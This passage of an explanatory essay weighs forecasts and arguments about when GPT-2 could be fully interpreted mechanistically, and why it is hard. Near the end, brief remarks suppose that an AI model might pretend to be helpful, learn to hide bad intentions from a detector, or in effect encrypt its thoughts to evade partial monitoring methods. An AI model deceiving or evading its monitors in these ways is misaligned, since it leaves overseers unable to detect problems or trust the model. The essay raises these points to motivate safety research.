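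Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is often cited for 2027, but his goal for that year is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model. The field's long-term aim, which he compares to a highly accurate MRI scanner, is to fully reveal a model's inner workings. A tool could detect lying in a model without anyone having explained how the model handles grammar, so Anthropic could reach its 2027 goal with GPT-2 still mostly unexplained. GPT-2 could also be explained before Anthropic reaches that goal, since the methods that explain it might be far too expensive to use on Anthropic's largest models.

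Nanda used to hope for full understanding but now thinks the most ambitious version of that vision is probably dead. He doesn't see a path to deeply and reliably understanding what advanced AI systems are thinking, at least not before competition pushes companies to deploy systems at or above human level. His doubt is about the largest models under time pressure, so a person could share it and still expect someone to fully interpret GPT-2 in the 2030s.

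| Who | Target | Date | Would it settle the question for the 2019 GPT-2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's market | Ambitious interpretability at GPT-2 level | 2028 | Unclear |
| Gao's essay | An interpretable GPT-1, then GPT-2 | None | No, because these are new models |
| Gao's interview | A fully interpretable GPT-3 | Within a few years of late 2025 | No, for the same reason |
| Ho | Fully decoded neural networks | 2028 | Presumably |
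| Amodei | Reliable detection of most problems in a model | 2027 | No |
| Nanda | Doubts deep, reliable understanding of advanced AI in time | None | No |

Nobody in the table has published a probability that GPT-2 will be fully interpreted by a given date. Gao's market and Ho's prediction share the date 2028, but this is probably a coincidence of round numbers, since the market's date is the deadline for a bet and Ho's prediction is about a much broader goal.

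### What a simple extrapolation would give

Without good forecasts, one can extrapolate from the size of the networks that researchers have explained so far. The growth rates in the following calculation are invented, so it is an illustration and not a forecast.

GPT-2 small has 124.4 million parameters. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32, so GPT-2 small is about 3.9 million times larger. The modular addition transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied has about 227,000 parameters, which makes GPT-2 small only about 550 times larger. If the size of the largest explained network grew by a constant factor every year, the time needed would be the logarithm of these ratios:

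| Starting point | Factor still to cover | Growing tenfold a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's 32-parameter network | 3.9 million | 6.6 years | 22 years |
| The modular addition transformer | 550 | 2.7 years | 9 years |

So estimates range from under three years to over twenty, depending on two choices that are hard to defend. One of them amounts to choosing a standard for full interpretation, since ARC's standard is much stricter than the ablation tests that the modular addition network passed.

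The shortest estimate has already proved wrong. Nanda and colleagues published their explanation in 2023. If the size of explained models had grown tenfold each year since then, it would have reached that of GPT-2 small by September 2026 at the latest, but nobody has explained GPT-2 small even to the standard of the 2023 explanation.

Parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to interpret. The modular addition network has 227,000 parameters, over 500 times as many as the 432-parameter network that ARC can't explain. Most of the larger network's neurons follow the same formula with different constants, so one description covers hundreds of them. A much smaller network without that repetition may need a longer explanation.

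How hard a network is to interpret also depends on what it has learned. The rule for adding modulo 113 can be stated in one sentence, but GPT-2's training text contains grammar, code, film titles and the habits of people on the internet, and each may need a separate explanation.

Difficulty may also grow faster than the number of parts, because the parts interact. A network with 550 times as many parts has about 300,000 times as many pairs of parts. If the work grew with the number of pairs, tenfold growth a year would take 5.5 years instead of 2.7. If most pairs turned out not to matter, as researchers who train sparse models hope, the 2.7-year figure would be more accurate.

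### The standard and the model

The definition of "interpreted" affects the forecast date more than any disagreement about the speed of research could. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announces "the first interpretable model", meaning that people can trace each token to concepts, training data and parts of the prompt. A forecaster who accepted this standard would say the date passed in February 2026. One who required ARC's standard might reasonably answer "never", since ARC hasn't met it even for a network with a few hundred parameters.

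Whether the model has to be GPT-2 itself matters almost as much. Researchers training a new model can choose a design that is easy to interpret and try again if the result isn't, while those explaining the 2019 model have to work with whatever training produced, including mechanisms that a cleaner model would never have learned. The forecast date for a purpose-trained model should therefore be earlier than for the original, unless the bridges between sparse and dense models improve a great deal.

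The obvious objection to purpose-trained models is the compute they need, which for OpenAI's sparse models was 100 to 1,000 times that of ordinary ones. Gao calls that range quite pessimistic, because his team focused on making the method work and hardly tried to make it efficient. He could also accept a hundredfold gap, which he equates to being one generation of GPT behind. He thinks an interpretable GPT-3 or GPT-4 would be extremely valuable for developing a theory of intelligence, even if nobody knew how to build another.

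The extra computation is probably not what delays success for a model as small as GPT-2. The sparse models stopped being interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and more spending doesn't automatically fix that. OpenAI says its results suggest there "may be a tractable path" to larger systems that people can understand, but it gives no date.

### Is there a short explanation to find?

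A forecast also depends on what a full explanation of GPT-2 would look like. Researchers may speed up if the model runs on a modest number of general mechanisms that they can learn to recognise, but not if it relies mostly on many unrelated rules of thumb, because each new rule will take as much work as the first.

Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* argues for optimism on the grounds that researchers can see every weight, activation and attention pattern, so whatever the model does is "fully observable if we just knew how to look". This is true, and it gives interpretability a large advantage over neuroscience. But ARC's 432 weights are fully observable too. With this access, researchers can always check an explanation against the network, but a short explanation may not exist.

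One researcher expected to find only a collection of heuristics in a TinyStories model, and wasn't sure that understanding it would reveal anything about GPT-4. Another replied that understanding it would still be a big advance, since GPT-4 and human minds might also be collections of heuristics.

Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small have 24,576 features at each point in the residual stream. At ten words per feature, a complete list of descriptions for 12 such points would be about 3 million words long, which a person reading 200 words a minute could finish in about six working weeks. An account of how the features affect one another would be far longer. There are 604 million pairs of features between two neighbouring layers, and at ten words per pair, reading about them would take some 250 years of full-time work. The account would be short enough to read only if nearly all of the pairs were irrelevant,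 or if a few general rules covered most of them.

Researchers also disagree about how to find the right units. Some critics think experiments can't make any progress until researchers have correctly guessed a lot about a network's true concepts. Gao considers the strongest version of this view refuted by SAEs, which rest on one crude guess, that each feature is active only occasionally. If progress required many correct guesses, SAEs should have produced random features, but in his view their features are clearly closer to the model's real concepts than single neurons are. The sparse models add a second guess, that most features don't interact, and circuits that used to need a tangle of SAE features became simple. He recommends adding constraints one at a time and keeping those that make the model easier to understand.

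This is a fair argument that progress is possible, but it doesn't show that full interpretation is possible. Two SAEs trained from different random starting points still learn many different features, and most of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model have no reliable rule. Each added constraint may also leave a remainder that fits no simple description. The sceptical speaker in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 debate, put most weight on such remainders, arguing that explanations failed to account for much of the models' performance and so ambitious success was probably far off. Even this speaker hesitated to be very confident that a new field would fail, and counted the early results on SAEs in its favour.

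### How much of the work can AI systems do?

Even if each of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons took one researcher only a day to explain by hand, as the simple circuits in OpenAI's sparse models did, the whole model would take one person 168 years at 220 working days a year. A team of 20 would need more than eight years. If AI systems could handle 95% of the neurons without supervision, the same team could explain the rest in about five months.

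Every short forecast therefore depends on automation, even if the forecaster doesn't say so. One defender of ambitious interpretability, replying to Gao's essay, said an approach should count as promising if it could lead somewhere given ten years of effort, plus maybe a lot of AI labour.

In 2026, AI systems already do much of the routine work, such as labelling the 10,000 pieces of Goodfire's decomposed model. Their weak point is accuracy, as shown by the mistakes in those labels and in GPT-5's description of the name circuit.

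Small error rates matter a lot when an explanation has many parts. Goodfire's researchers needed about 150 pieces to account for one pronoun. If each piece's description independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 150 were right would be about 1 in 2,000. At 99% the chance would be 22%, and at 99.9% it would be 86%. An explanation can still hold if a few descriptions are wrong, but an automated method needs an error rate far below what a person would notice by skimming its output.

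People also have to be able to tell good automated research from bad, or more AI labour won't help. Gao, writing about AI safety research in general, says one can check whether an AI is capable by asking it to do something hard, such as making a trillion dollars, but it is much harder to check whether safety research is any good. He suggests demanding something stricter than necessary but easy to verify, and mentions an improved form of causal scrubbing combined with the kind of mathematical theory that ARC is working on.

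Interpretability research is easier to automate in one respect, because a computer can run an ablation, check a compact proof or measure a loss without human judgment. An AI system could make thousands of attempts and keep the best, but it would also exploit any weakness in the test. The pruning method that found a neat circuit for a nonsense task did so without an AI researcher, and an AI researcher working nonstop would find many more such circuits. Automation would probably speed up progress most on the strictest tests, which current methods fail.

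Expectations for the coming years vary widely. In *AI 2040*, a scenario of how AI might develop, AI systems do interpretability research, and in 2035 their methods begin to clearly beat common-sense observation of a model's behaviour. Some readers found this much too slow. One pointed out that the field is only about six years old and that most of its progress came in the last three. This reader expected growing human interest alone to produce 1.5 to 6 times as much progress in the next three years as in the field's whole history, and AI assistance to raise that to 4 to 80 times as much. Another reader thought that methods based on models' internals were a bit useful in mid-2026 and, if AI developed as in the scenario, would be modestly useful in 2029 and very useful in 2035. This reader didn't expect most of these methods to be mechanistic interpretability.

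These are informal guesses, and "progress" has no unit. But if someone who follows the field closely can't say whether AI will multiply progress by 4 or by 80, a forecast for GPT-2 that depends on AI labour can't be precise to within a few years.

### How many people are still trying?

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers around 2020 to hundreds by 2025, but most aren't trying to explain a whole model. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes an awkward moment for the field, in which technical progress is incredibly fast but outsiders' responses range from sceptical to dismissive. He wrote it for Goodfire and Anthropic's August 2025 meeting on the next five years of interpretability.

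Part of the field has since turned to what its supporters call pragmatic interpretability. They start from a practical problem, such as detecting deception, and use whatever method helps, even if it leaves most of the network unexplained. One reader of Gao's essay was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches. Gao replied that the essay was his personal opinion and didn't necessarily represent OpenAI's interpretability team, so the whole team may not be committed to the ambitious goal.

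Gao argues for the ambitious approach mainly by analogy with fixing software. A programmer can print a few values and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger to watch the program run step by step. Printing is quicker to set up, but each run gives only a little information, and the programmer may hold a false theory for a long time. Gao thinks full understanding would help most where behaviour alone can't distinguish two theories, for example whether a model is sincerely helpful or only pretending. He also expects it to remain useful when AI systems no longer resemble today's, because people who know why a safety method works can tell when it is about to stop working.

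A reader who agreed with him added that if developers keep adjusting a model until a detector for bad intentions stops flagging it, the model may have lost those intentions or may only have become better at hiding them. This limits how much developers can rely on a partial method. With a full explanation, they could find and correct the cause of the problem, and hiding might be harder. Another reader thought this understated the problem, because an AI might in effect encrypt its thoughts and leave a partial method with nothing to detect.

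The pragmatists' reply is mostly about time and feasibility. The critic who argued that no person could hold all of a model's detail in their head still wants the ambitious projects to continue, because they may produce new tools and are more likely to carry over to future systems. He dislikes the habit of describing how good a result would be when it is probably impossible. The two camps disagree more about how to describe the aim than about which experiments to run. It is therefore often unclear whether a given researcher counts as working on the full interpretation of GPT-2, which is one reason nobody has a reliable headcount.

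Researchers still seem interested in fully interpreting small models. ARC and Goodfire are still working on small networks, and a workshop on using statistical physics for ambitious interpretability had taken place by June 2026. One reader of Gao's essay circulated a proposal for a new laboratory that would fully understand one-layer models before moving on to two layers and then four. But if interpreting GPT-2 depends on a few small teams, the date can shift by years when one of them succeeds, loses its funding or changes its mind. None of the forecasts are conditional on how many people keep working on the problem.
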